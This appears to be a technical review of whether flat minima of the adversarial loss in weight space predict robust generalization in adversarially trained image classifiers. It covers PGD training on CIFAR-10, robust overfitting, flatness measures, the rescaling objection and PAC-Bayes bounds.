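# Flatness of the Adversarial Loss in Weight Space as a Predictor of Robust Generalization

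## Adversarial training, the robust generalization gap and the idea of flat minima

A neural network that classifies images well can still fail on adversarial examples, which are images altered to cause an error, within a fixed limit small enough that they look unchanged to a person. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns at every step from adversarial examples generated against its current state. Networks trained this way resist attacks on their training images far better than attacks on new ones. One proposed explanation is that training ends at a sharp solution, where small changes to the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) raise the loss steeply. On this account, a flat solution, where such changes barely raise the loss, should keep more of its robustness on new images.

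Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses, a minimization with a maximization inside it. For a training set of $n$ images it reads

$$\min_{w}\ \rho(w), \qquad \rho(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i'),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$, $x_i$ is an image with label $y_i$, and $\ell$ is the classification loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the right label a low probability. The inner maximum is the highest loss over all permitted versions $x_i'$ of the image $x_i$. The adversarial loss $\rho(w)$ is the average of these maxima over the images.

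Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, divided into ten classes. The usual limit $\epsilon$ is an L-infinity distance of 8/255, which lets the attack change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

For a deep network the inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point within the limit and repeats the update

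$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell(f_w(x^{t}),y)\big).$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The attack moves every value by $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ brings any value that has moved beyond the limit back within it. PGD-10 takes ten such steps, commonly with $\alpha$ = 2/255. Training then updates the weights with an ordinary gradient step on the attacked images.

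PGD could in principle miss adversarial examples with much higher loss than those it finds. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, without outliers. Researchers still prefer AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, for final evaluations. It gives lower figures for robust accuracy, the share of examples classified correctly under attack (robust error is the remaining share). *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo et al., 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 57.80% against PGD-10 and 51.90% against AutoAttack.

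Robust accuracy on test images is low even when the network has learned to resist attacks on its training images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network that fully fit the CIFAR-10 training set under attack but reached 47% robust accuracy on the test set, about 50 points lower. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) with PGD-10 and the 8/255 limit. Its final robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images. This 41-point difference is the robust generalization gap. Ordinary training, on unattacked images, leaves a gap below 10 points between training and test accuracy.

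Later networks show the same pattern. For *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 models on CIFAR-10 and found robust generalization gaps from 0 to 70 points. Some models reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but no model exceeded 65% on the test set. *Does Order Matter* (2026) calls robust generalization a persistent challenge.

A lack of data may also explain the robust generalization gap. Schmidt and colleagues argued that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning, based on a toy problem in which two classes form overlapping Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions. A single example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier with 1% error. Learning a classifier that also withstands attacks of a fixed size takes a number of examples that grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, whatever the learning algorithm. In such a problem, no choice of weights,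 flat or sharp, could make up for missing data. CIFAR-10 is not a pair of Gaussian clouds, so the result does not establish how much of the 41 points a lack of data explains, but it is a reason not to expect flatness to explain all of them.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Much of the gap opens late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked the robust test error of a CIFAR-10 network throughout training. The error fell to a minimum of 43.2% shortly after epoch 100, when the training schedule first cut the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). After that, the adversarial loss on training images kept falling, but robust test error rose to 51.4%. They called this robust overfitting. They also found it on three other image datasets, most severely on ImageNet, where further training of published models raised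 robust test error from 62.7% to 85.5% at a perturbation limit of 4/255. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, practitioners usually train for as long as they can, and test performance does not suffer.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the best robustness on held-out data instead of the last one. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to choose the checkpoint and obtained a robust test error of 46.9% with a ResNet-18. Choosing it on the test set, which is cheating, gave 46.7%. They also tried penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images, but none of these beat early stopping. Combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images was the only method that clearly did better, with an error of 40.2%.

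Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness, had a published robust error of 43.4%. Plain adversarial training reached 42.3% with the same architecture and attack when Rice and colleagues used its best checkpoint. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last therefore partly measures the effect of stopping time, which can also confound any link between flatness and robustness across methods.

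Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, observed that during overfitting, the adversarial loss on test images deteriorates more than robust error does. The loss reached about 4, whereas giving all ten classes equal probability would yield about 2.3. Most of the excess came from images the network already misclassified, on which its loss was extremely high, though the loss also rose on correctly classified images. A measure of flatness may therefore track test loss well but robust test accuracy less well.

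The harm done by long training has some theoretical support. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) derives a bound on generalization error that grows with the strength of the attack and the number of training steps. The result covers convex losses, which have no separate valleys, but the losses of neural networks are not convex. It also does not use flatness.

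### Two loss landscapes

A network's loss depends on its inputs and its weights, and it can be flat with respect to either. The input loss landscape is the loss as a function of the image, with the weights fixed. Adversarial training flattens it directly, since the objective penalizes any permitted change to a training image that raises the loss. The weight loss landscape is the loss as a function of the weights, with the data fixed. The objective above does not require this landscape to be flat. Training stops at some $w$ where $\rho(w)$ is low, but $\rho$ may be high a short distance away.

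As Wu and colleagues described it, an attack on an input finds the worst case for one image at a time, while a change to the weights affects the loss on all images at once. A harmful weight change is therefore a worst case for the model as a whole, which they saw as a reason to study the weights as well as the inputs. Because the loss being measured is the adversarial loss, the attack has to run again each time the weights change.

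### Why a flat minimum might generalize

Adversarial training lowers the adversarial loss on the training images, but users care about the loss on new test images. Both losses depend on the same weights, and the images come from the same source, so the two loss surfaces over weight space should look similar. They will not match exactly, so the lowest point of the training surface is generally not the lowest point of the test surface. In the simplest model, the test surface is a slightly shifted copy of the training surface.

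With a single weight the arithmetic is short. Suppose that near its minimum $w^*$ the training loss is $c+\tfrac{a}{2}(w-w^*)^2$, where $c$ is the height of the valley floor and $a$ is its curvature. Shift the curve sideways by $s$, and the test loss at $w^*$ is

$$c+\tfrac{a}{2}s^2.$$

A shift of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss in a flat valley with $a=2$ and 1 in a sharp valley with $a=200$. Stutz and colleagues likewise argue that the best weights for test examples do not coincide with the minimum found on training examples, and that flatness keeps the loss from rising much between the two. A real network has millions of weights and a different curvature in each direction, so the increase depends on the curvature along the direction of the shift, which nobody knows in advance. This argument also assumes that the shift is about as large for flat minima as for sharp ones.

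The idea of flat minima is much older than adversarial training. In 1994, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays below a tolerated level. They argued that weights in a flat region need only low precision and so can be described in fewer bits. By the principle of minimum description length, such simpler networks should generalize better. Their argument also needed a "closeness assumption" that minima on the training set lie near weights that suit the true relation between inputs and outputs. In the shifted-surface picture, this means assuming that $s$ is small.

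Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues applied the idea to modern networks in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). They trained six networks twice, once using a batch of 256 examples for each weight update and once using a tenth of the training data. Both versions fit the training data almost perfectly, but the large-batch version did 0.2 to 5.3 points worse on test data in all six cases, and its minima were roughly 10 to 100 times sharper. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, their sharpness score (the largest relative rise in loss within a small box around the weights) was about 9 with small batches and 925 with large ones.

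Those experiments show that sharpness and poor generalization occur together when the batch size changes, but not that one causes the other. They also concern a different failure from robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy peaks and then declines. Keskar and colleagues stressed that test accuracy in their runs did not follow this pattern, so early stopping would not have helped. Evidence from ordinary training makes the flatness hypothesis worth testing in adversarial training, but does not establish it there.

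The link between flatness and generalization is unsettled even for ordinary training. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes it as a widely discussed heuristic and a subtle relationship. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) analyses small networks theoretically and finds that flatness alone does not ensure generalization under logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, because the loss landscape becomes flat as the training loss approaches zero.

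### A small gap is not the same as high robust accuracy

In the formula above, flatness reduces the term $\tfrac{a}{2}s^2$ but does not change the floor $c$. Accuracy can be split in a similar way, since robust test accuracy equals robust training accuracy minus the gap. Suppose network A has a robust accuracy of 50% on training images and 48% on test images, a gap of 2 points, while network B has 80% and 56%, a gap of 24 points. Network A generalizes better as measured by the gap, but network B is the better choice against an attacker because its robust test accuracy is higher. At the extreme, a program that labels every picture "ship" scores 10% on both sets, attacked or not, and has no gap.

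Real networks differ in the same way. Wu and colleagues' network had a robust training accuracy of only about 60% at around epoch 100, when early stopping would halt it, against 84% at the end of training. Early stopping therefore narrows the gap by both lowering training accuracy and raising test accuracy, but only the rise in test accuracy makes the network more robust. Luo and colleagues trained several architectures with adversarial weight perturbation, a method that disturbs the weights as well as the inputs during training. On the older VGG-16 architecture, the gap was 3.47 points and robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.97%. On WRN-28-10, a wide residual network, both were higher, at 6.90 points and 51.90%.

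"Flatness helps robust generalization" can therefore mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Flatness goes with a small robust generalization gap. Wu and colleagues reported a clear correlation of this kind. Kim and colleagues, with many more models, found the correlation poor and sometimes reversed.
- Flatness goes with high robust test accuracy. Stutz and colleagues found that more robust models generally lie in flatter minima. Wu and colleagues expected a benefit only where robust training accuracy is also high.
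- Flatness causes a smaller gap or higher robust test accuracy. Correlations cannot establish this, because a choice such as when to stop training can change flatness and robustness together. It takes experiments that flatten the loss on purpose, and even these need a check on whether the intervention changed something else, such as how closely the network fits its training data.

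## How flatness of the adversarial loss is measured

Most methods measure how flat the adversarial loss is around a network's trained weights by changing the weights and recording how much the loss rises. Others use the loss's derivatives. The methods differ in which weight changes they try, how large the changes are, and whether they rerun the attack on the images afterwards. These choices can change which of two networks counts as flatter.

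### Plots along random directions

The simplest approach is to move the weights along a straight line and plot the loss. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues drew a random direction $d$, with one Gaussian entry for each weight, and plotted

$$g(\alpha)=\rho(w+\alpha d)$$

for a range of positive and negative steps $\alpha$.

A step of a given length disturbs a network with small weights more than a network with large ones, so the direction has to match the size of the weights. Wu and colleagues used filter normalization, which Li, Xu and colleagues introduced for ordinary training in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2018). A filter is a block of weights that responds to one pattern in the image. The method rescales the part of $d$ that belongs to filter $j$ of layer $l$ to the length of the filter itself:

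$$d_{l,j}\leftarrow\frac{d_{l,j}}{\|d_{l,j}\|}\,\|w_{l,j}\|.$$

A step of $\alpha=0.1$ then changes every filter by 10% of its length.

Stutz and colleagues normalized whole layers instead. When they tried filter normalization on the same networks, the curves generally looked flatter, mainly because the steps were shorter. For their baseline network, the normalized direction had an average length of about 21 with filter normalization and 33 with layer normalization. Plots are therefore comparable only if they use the same normalization.

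To check that their curves did not depend on which random direction they chose, Wu and colleagues repeated them with ten random directions and got very similar shapes. They also made some two-dimensional plots, which agreed with the curves but took about four days per network on one graphics card, compared with two hours for a curve. Ten similar curves can still all miss a few directions in which the loss rises very fast, because in a space with millions of dimensions, almost every random direction mixes steep and flat directions in similar proportions.

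### Why the attack must run again

In $g(\alpha)$, the adversarial loss at each step is the highest loss that an attack can cause on the changed network. Wu and colleagues therefore ran PGD afresh for every value of $\alpha$. A cheaper method is to attack the original network once and reuse the resulting images $x_i'$ along the whole line, which gives

$$\tilde g(\alpha)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_{w+\alpha d}(x_i'),\,y_i\big)\ \le\ g(\alpha).$$

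The inequality holds because $g(\alpha)$ takes the maximum over all permitted versions of each image, and $x_i'$ is only one of them. With an exact attack, the two curves meet at $\alpha=0$. Elsewhere, $\tilde g$ rises less than $g$ because the reused images were computed for the old weights, so the minimum looks flatter than it is. The gap between the curves can also differ between networks, which can change how they rank by flatness.

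Two early studies did not find the link they expected between robustness and flatness in weight space. In *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018) compared two ResNets that both reached about 90% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Under attack, the ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell to 0.0% and the adversarially trained network's to 44.71%. Both networks' loss surfaces over the weights were wide and flat, with no obvious difference, but their loss surfaces over the inputs differed clearly.

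Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, took a ResNet-32 trained on clean images and fine-tuned copies of it on a mixture of clean and attacked images. The attacks were a single gradient step, PGD, and a method that shifts pixels instead of recolouring them. The original network's loss landscape looked smoothest and that of the copy trained on single-step attacks looked sharpest, although they had expected fine-tuning to flatten the landscape.

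Wu and colleagues attribute both results to reused adversarial examples, which they say severely underestimate the loss of the changed network. Stutz and colleagues say they recompute their attacks for the same reason.

This explanation fits the result of Yu and colleagues reasonably well, since an underestimate could hide a difference between two loss surfaces. Their result is also only indirect evidence about robust generalization, because they compared a robust network with a non-robust one rather than two adversarially trained networks with different generalization gaps.

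The explanation is less complete for Prabhu and colleagues' result. An underestimate makes a landscape look too flat, so it can explain why their fine-tuned networks looked sharper only if it affected the original network more. They also used an unusual training method, generating one adversarial example per image in advance instead of new ones at every step, and they warned that fine-tuning might lead to sharper minima than training from scratch. Their plotting and training methods both differ from those of Wu and colleagues, so the comparison cannot show which difference produced the surprising result.

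### Average-case and worst-case flatness

A curve has to be judged by eye. Stutz and colleagues replaced it with two numbers, both computed from the rise in adversarial loss within a neighbourhood of the weights. The neighbourhood contains every weight change $\nu$ that is small relative to the weights in each layer $l$:

$$B_\xi(w)=\big\{\,w+\nu:\ \|\nu^{(l)}\|_2\le\xi\,\|w^{(l)}\|_2\ \text{ for every layer } l\,\big\}.$$

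Average-case flatness is the mean rise over random changes from this neighbourhood,

$$F_{\text{avg}}(w)=\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\rho(w+\nu)\big]-\rho(w),$$

and worst-case flatness is the largest rise,

$$F_{\text{worst}}(w)=\max_{\nu}\,\rho(w+\nu)-\rho(w).$$

Lower values mean a flatter loss in both cases, so "flatness" here is a measure of sharpness. In each formula, $\rho(w+\nu)$ is computed with a new attack on the perturbed network. Subtracting $\rho(w)$, the loss at the original weights, keeps a network from counting as sharp merely because its loss is high everywhere.

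For the average-case value, Stutz and colleagues set $\xi=0.5$, which lets each layer's weights change by up to half their norm. They drew ten random weight changes for each batch of 128 images and attacked each changed network with 20 steps of PGD. For the worst-case value, they set $\xi=0.00075$, more than 600 times smaller, and searched jointly for changes to the weights and the images. Each of 20 iterations took a gradient step on both to increase the loss, then brought any change that exceeded its limit back within it. They kept the worst of ten restarts.

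Even so, the worst-case rise is usually larger than the average-case rise. Their baseline, a ResNet-18 after plain adversarial training without early stopping, scores 1.21 on average-case flatness and 6.48 on worst-case flatness. Wu and colleagues observed the same contrast in their own network. Random weight changes clearly raised the adversarial loss only at a relative size of 1, as large as the weights themselves, while an adversarial change of relative size 0.005 raised it far more. This happens because, in a high-dimensional weight space, a random change lies almost entirely along directions that barely affect the loss.

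Stutz and colleagues found that flatness values fluctuated too much during training to show a clear trend when the neighbourhood was very small, and that the worst-case loss quickly became unreasonably high when it was large. For worst-case flatness, they used a neighbourhood size of 0.00075 to compare methods but 0.003 to follow a single training run, so the values from the two experiments are not on the same scale.

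The worst-case measure also varies more from one training run to the next. The baseline's worst-case value fell from 6.49 to 5.1 when it was retrained with the same settings, so a difference of one point between two training methods may be chance. The average-case value varies little across random draws of weight changes. Its standard deviation is at most 0.3 for almost all the networks tested.

Researchers must also choose which images to use. Stutz and colleagues computed their main values on the first 1,000 test images, which they also used to measure robustness. These values describe the network on new data, but they don't strictly predict robustness, since anyone with labelled test images could measure robust accuracy directly. Average-case flatness computed on training images still tracked test robustness, though less closely. Kim and colleagues used training images for all their measures.

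### When plots and measurements disagree

Plots of the loss along random directions can be misleading about the worst case. Stutz and colleagues plotted the loss of a network trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). It looked flatter than the baseline along random directions but very sharp along adversarial directions, which they chose to raise the loss as much as possible.

The measured worst-case value contradicts that second impression. It is 2.68 for the AWP network and 6.48 for the baseline, so by this measure the AWP network is flatter in adversarial directions too. The scale of the plots may explain the conflict. The adversarial curves extend to a relative change of 0.025, about 33 times the 0.00075 used for the measurement, and a loss can be flat close to the minimum and steep further out.

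Plots of the loss along random directions can also mislead. Stutz and colleagues found that training with smaller batches, or with the optimizer Adam, made networks more robust although their minima looked less flat than the baseline's. They concluded that visual inspection doesn't give a clear, objective picture of flatness. The height of the loss also matters, and a plot doesn't show how much flatness is enough.

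### Hessian eigenvalue and trace

An older approach uses only the curvature at the trained weights. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with the entry $\partial^2 L/\partial w_j\,\partial w_k$ for each pair of weights. At a minimum the slope is zero, and a small change $\nu$ raises the loss by about

$$L(w+\nu)-L(w)\approx\tfrac12\,\nu^{\top}H\,\nu.$$

The eigenvalues of $H$ are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature along the most sharply curved of these directions. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the classical measure of flatness.

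If $N$ weights change by a vector of norm $r$, the loss rises by about $\tfrac12 r^2\lambda_{\max}$ in the worst direction and by about $\tfrac12 r^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/N$ on average over all directions, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian $H$. The average rise therefore depends on the mean eigenvalue, which is tiny if most directions are nearly flat. These formulas hold only for small changes, so they don't cover changes as large as half the norm of each layer's weights, which the average-case measure of Stutz and colleagues allows.

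Stutz and colleagues also reported $\lambda_{\max}$ for several adversarially trained networks, but they computed it from the loss on clean images, so it describes a different loss surface from their average-case and worst-case flatness values.

### The rescaling objection

In 2017, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised a basic objection to such measures in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*. Rescaling a network's weights can give it almost any sharpness without changing its predictions.

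The activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so multiplying its input by a positive number $a$ multiplies its output by $a$. In a two-layer network, $f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$, multiplying $W_1$ by $a$ and dividing $W_2$ by $a$ therefore leaves every output unchanged. But a fixed step in $W_2$ now acts on signals $a$ times as large, so the curvature with respect to $W_2$ grows by a factor of $a^2$. With $a=100$, it is 10,000 times as large. Since two networks that compute the same function can differ this much in sharpness, sharpness in this sense cannot determine how well a network generalizes.

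Stutz and colleagues reply that the objection does not apply to neighbourhoods that scale with the weights. When $W_1$ grows by a factor of $a$, the permitted changes to $W_1$ grow by the same factor, and the permitted changes to $W_2$ shrink along with $W_2$. Every permitted change to the old network then has a counterpart in the new network that produces the same outputs, so the mean and largest rises in the loss stay the same. Wu and colleagues limit their weight perturbations relative to each layer for this reason, and because typical weight sizes differ between layers.

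Stutz and colleagues tested how the scale of the weights affects measures of sharpness by multiplying the weights and biases of all convolutional layers in their baseline network by 2 or by 0.5. Batch normalization after each of these layers returns its output to a standard spread, which cancels the change of scale. The original network and both rescaled versions therefore had the same robust error under AutoAttack, 62.8%.

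| Version of the network | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights halved | 7936 | 1.36 | 6.50 |
| Original | 1990 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Weights doubled | 505 | 1.27 | 6.49 |

Theory predicts the eigenvalues closely. If multiplying the weights by $s$ leaves the loss unchanged, so that $L(sw)=L(w)$ for all $w$, then differentiating twice gives

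$$H(sw)=\frac{1}{s^2}\,H(w).$$

Doubling the weights should therefore divide every eigenvalue by four, and halving the weights should multiply it by four. For an eigenvalue of 1990, this gives 497.5 and 7960, within 2% of the measured 505 and 7936. Stutz and colleagues attribute the small differences in the two flatness columns to randomness in the computation.

A factor of four is large compared with the differences between training methods. The same paper reports an eigenvalue of 947 for TRADES and 1200 for AWP, both between the values for the original baseline and its doubled copy. Training methods can produce weights of different sizes, for instance because they penalize large weights more or less strongly, so differences in raw eigenvalues may partly reflect differences in weight size.

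Neighbourhoods defined layer by layer still leave some ambiguity. Multiplying the weights into a single neuron by $a$ and dividing the weights out of it by $a$ also keeps the outputs the same, but it changes the relative sizes of the weights within each layer, and a limit based on the layer's total norm does not account for this. The relative flatness of Petzka and colleagues, a curvature measure for a single layer, is also unaffected by this rescaling.

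### PAC-Bayes flatness and estimated sharpness

Kim and colleagues compared four flatness measures. One is average-case flatness, computed with the same neighbourhood size and number of random changes that Stutz and colleagues used, but with ten-step attacks. The other three come from research on ordinary training.

The measure they call *pacbayes_flat* takes its name from PAC-Bayes bounds, theoretical limits on the error of a network whose weights contain random noise. It fixes the damage in advance and asks how much noise is needed to cause it. Let $E(w)$ be the share of examples that the network gets wrong, and let $\sigma'$ be the highest level of Gaussian noise $u$ for which

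$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[E(w+u)-E(w)\big]<0.1.$$

The measure is $1/\sigma'$, where $\sigma'$ is the strength of noise a network tolerates before losing ten points of accuracy, so lower values mean flatter. The paper's appendix gives the opposite reading, which contradicts the formula. The noise has the same absolute size for every weight, so rescaling the weights can change the result. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by merging each batch normalization layer into the convolutional layer before it.

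Estimated sharpness is a worst-case measure:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|v\|_2\le r}\ \ell\big(f_{w+v}(x),y\big)-\ell\big(f_w(x),y\big)\Big],\qquad r=0.1.$$

Kim and colleagues approximated the maximum with a single gradient step. For small $r$, the loss rises after this step by roughly $r$ times the length of the gradient, so the result depends heavily on the slope of the loss at the current weights and less on its curvature. The limit on $v$ is absolute, so the rescaling objection applies to this measure. A scale-invariant version divides each entry of $v$ by the size of the corresponding weight before applying the limit. Because it treats every weight separately, it is also unaffected by rescaling single neurons.

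They calculated each of these three measures once on clean images and once on PGD-10 examples. Even in the second case, the formulas describe how the loss on fixed adversarial examples responds to a weight change, without a new attack on the changed network. Wu and colleagues criticized this same quantity in the earlier plots. A weak correlation for one of these measures is therefore not necessarily evidence against average-case flatness, the only one of the four whose formula includes a new attack.

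### Scale invariance does not remove the effect of confidence

Scale invariance covers only rescalings that leave the network's outputs unchanged. Doubling the last layer's weights changes the outputs because it doubles all the logits, the scores from which the network computes its class probabilities. The highest score still belongs to the same class, so every prediction stays the same, but the network assigns that class a higher probability.

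An invented example shows how the scale of the logits affects measured flatness. In a two-class classifier, the margin $m$ is the logit of the right class minus the logit of the wrong one, and the logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. If the network misclassifies an image with $m=-5$, the loss is 5.01. A weight change that makes all logits 20% larger moves the margin to $-6$ and raises the loss by about 1, to 6.00. If all the original logits are doubled, the margin starts at $-10$, and the same relative change moves it to $-12$ and raises the loss by about 2. The more confident network looks twice as sharp, even though the network makes the same mistake in all four cases.

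The same holds for cross-entropy with many classes. When a network is confidently wrong, its loss is close to the highest logit minus the logit of the correct class. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles this difference at the original weights and at every perturbed set in the relative neighbourhood. Average-case and worst-case flatness on such images therefore both double, even though both measures are scale-invariant.

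On images that the network classifies correctly, confidence has the opposite effect. With $m=5$, a change that shrinks the logits by 20% raises the loss by about 0.011. If the logits are first doubled, the same 20% shrinkage raises it by only about 0.0003. Overconfidence can make the loss look flat on training images that the network has learned to classify correctly under attack, and sharp on test images, many of which it gets wrong.

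Label smoothing, which trains a network towards less extreme probabilities, lowered the average-case flatness measure of Stutz and colleagues' baseline from 1.21 to 0.65 and the worst-case measure from 6.48 to 2.72. Robust error fell only from 62.8% to 61.2%. They point out that when the adversarial loss is above about 2.3, as it usually is during robust overfitting, lowering it mostly makes wrong answers less confident without correcting them, so robust error changes little. *Pacbayes_flat* avoids part of the problem because it counts errors, so growing confidence in a wrong answer does not raise it.

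## Theory: generalization bounds that contain a flatness term

A generalization bound is a proven upper limit on a model's error on new data, computed from its training error and another of its properties. Wu and colleagues use a bound with a flatness term to argue that flattening the adversarial loss narrows the robust generalization gap. Their bound is a PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bound, as is the one behind a later method that penalizes the trace of the Hessian.

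### What a PAC-Bayes bound limits

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomized network, which adds fresh random noise to its trained weights before each prediction. With high probability, the expected error of this noisy network on new data is at most the sum of three terms:

- the training error of the network without noise;
- a flatness term, which is the average rise in training error that the noise causes;
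- a complexity term, which grows with the distance between the trained weights and a guess made before training, and shrinks as the number of training examples grows.

The prior is a probability distribution over weights that must not depend on the training data. The complexity term measures how far the trained weights are from the prior's center, relative to the size of the noise added to the weights. Adding more noise therefore lowers the complexity term but usually raises the flatness term. A flat minimum helps because it allows more noise for the same rise in training error. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument that weights in a flat region need only low precision rests on the same trade-off.

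*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) gives the bound in this three-part form for ordinary training, and *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu and colleagues) extends it to adversarial training. The theorem requires only that each example's loss lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the weights and that example, so the loss can be 1 if any permitted version of the image fools the network and 0 otherwise.

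Let $\hat R(w)$ be the resulting robust error on the $n$ training images and $R(w)$ the expected robust error on new images. Let $u$ be the noise, $P$ the prior and $Q$ the distribution of the noisy weights $w+u$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set,

$$\mathbb{E}_u[R(w+u)]\le \hat R(w)+\Big\{\mathbb{E}_u[\hat R(w+u)]-\hat R(w)\Big\}+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}{n}}.$$

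The term in braces is the flatness term. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Wu and colleagues first print the bound with the logarithm outside the division by $n$, which would put the last term above 15 on CIFAR-10 (with $\delta=0.05$) for any network. This looks like a misprint, because their next formula correctly divides the logarithm by $n$.

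The robust errors in this formula are exact worst-case errors. PGD may underestimate them, so substituting PGD measurements does not give a strict guarantee.

### The complexity term for Gaussian noise

Wu and colleagues chose Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ for every weight, and a Gaussian prior with the same standard deviation centred at zero. For a weight vector $v$, the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

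$$\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}=\frac{\|v\|^2-\|v-w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The divergence is the average of this quantity over $v=w+u$. The noise contributes equally to both squared lengths and cancels, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Neyshabur and colleagues give the same expression. Wu and colleagues then set the noise in proportion to the weights, $\sigma=\alpha\|w\|$, so the divergence becomes $1/(2\alpha^2)$, which they incorrectly give as $1/(2\alpha)$. Either value is the same for every network, and they conclude that the flatness term bounds the robust generalization gap.

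### Gaps in the argument

The left side of the bound is the error of the noisy network. Bounding the error of the deployed network, which has no noise, takes a further argument. *S2O* (2026) describes a condition under which a PAC-Bayes bound also covers the unperturbed network: with probability at least one half, the noise must change every output by less than a quarter of a chosen margin on all images. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) extends PAC-Bayes bounds to the unperturbed network for smooth losses by adding a penalty term. Wu and colleagues include neither step.

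Their prior also violates the theorem's main condition, that the prior not depend on the training data. Its spread is $\alpha\|w\|$, which depends on the learned weights and therefore on the data. The usual repair is to choose a list of possible spreads before training, prove the bound for all of them at once, and use whichever fits best. This loosens the bound only slightly. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) allows for 20,000 preset values, which adds $\ln 20{,}000\approx 9.9$ to the bound's logarithmic term before the division by $n$.

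A larger problem is the final step, in which Wu and colleagues replace the average over noise with a maximum. An average cannot exceed a maximum over the same region, so the inequality still holds if the region contains the noise. (Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, but in high dimensions almost all of it has nearly the same length.) Their training method, AWP, is designed to reduce this maximum, and they say that this theoretically justifies the method.

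However, the bound does not explain AWP's benefit, because lowering the maximum need not lower the average. Random changes of the size used in AWP barely raise the adversarial loss, so the average has almost no room to fall. If the bound explained the benefit, training with random noise should work at least as well as AWP, since it targets the bound's flatness term. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, random perturbations hardly improved robust test accuracy up to a relative size of 0.3 and began to reduce it at 0.6, whereas worst-case perturbations of 0.001 to 0.01 clearly improved it.

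### A numerical check

Wu and colleagues do not put numbers into the bound, so the figures here come from a separate calculation. Take a ResNet-18 with $N$ = 11 million weights, $n$ = 50,000 training images and $\delta=0.05$. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt N$. If $r$ is this length divided by the norm of the weights, then $\alpha=r/\sqrt N$ and

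$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac{1}{2\alpha^2}=\frac{N}{2r^2}.$$

For a total perturbation of 0.5% of the weight norm, a size that Wu and colleagues use for AWP, $r=0.005$ and $\alpha\approx 1.5\times10^{-6}$. The divergence is then $2.2\times10^{11}$, and the complexity term is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2.2\times10^{11}}{50{,}000}}\approx 8{,}400.$$

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so an upper bound of 8,400 is uninformative. The flatness term is a difference between two error rates, so it cannot exceed 1 either. Even the largest possible difference in flatness between two networks would therefore be negligible compared with the complexity term.

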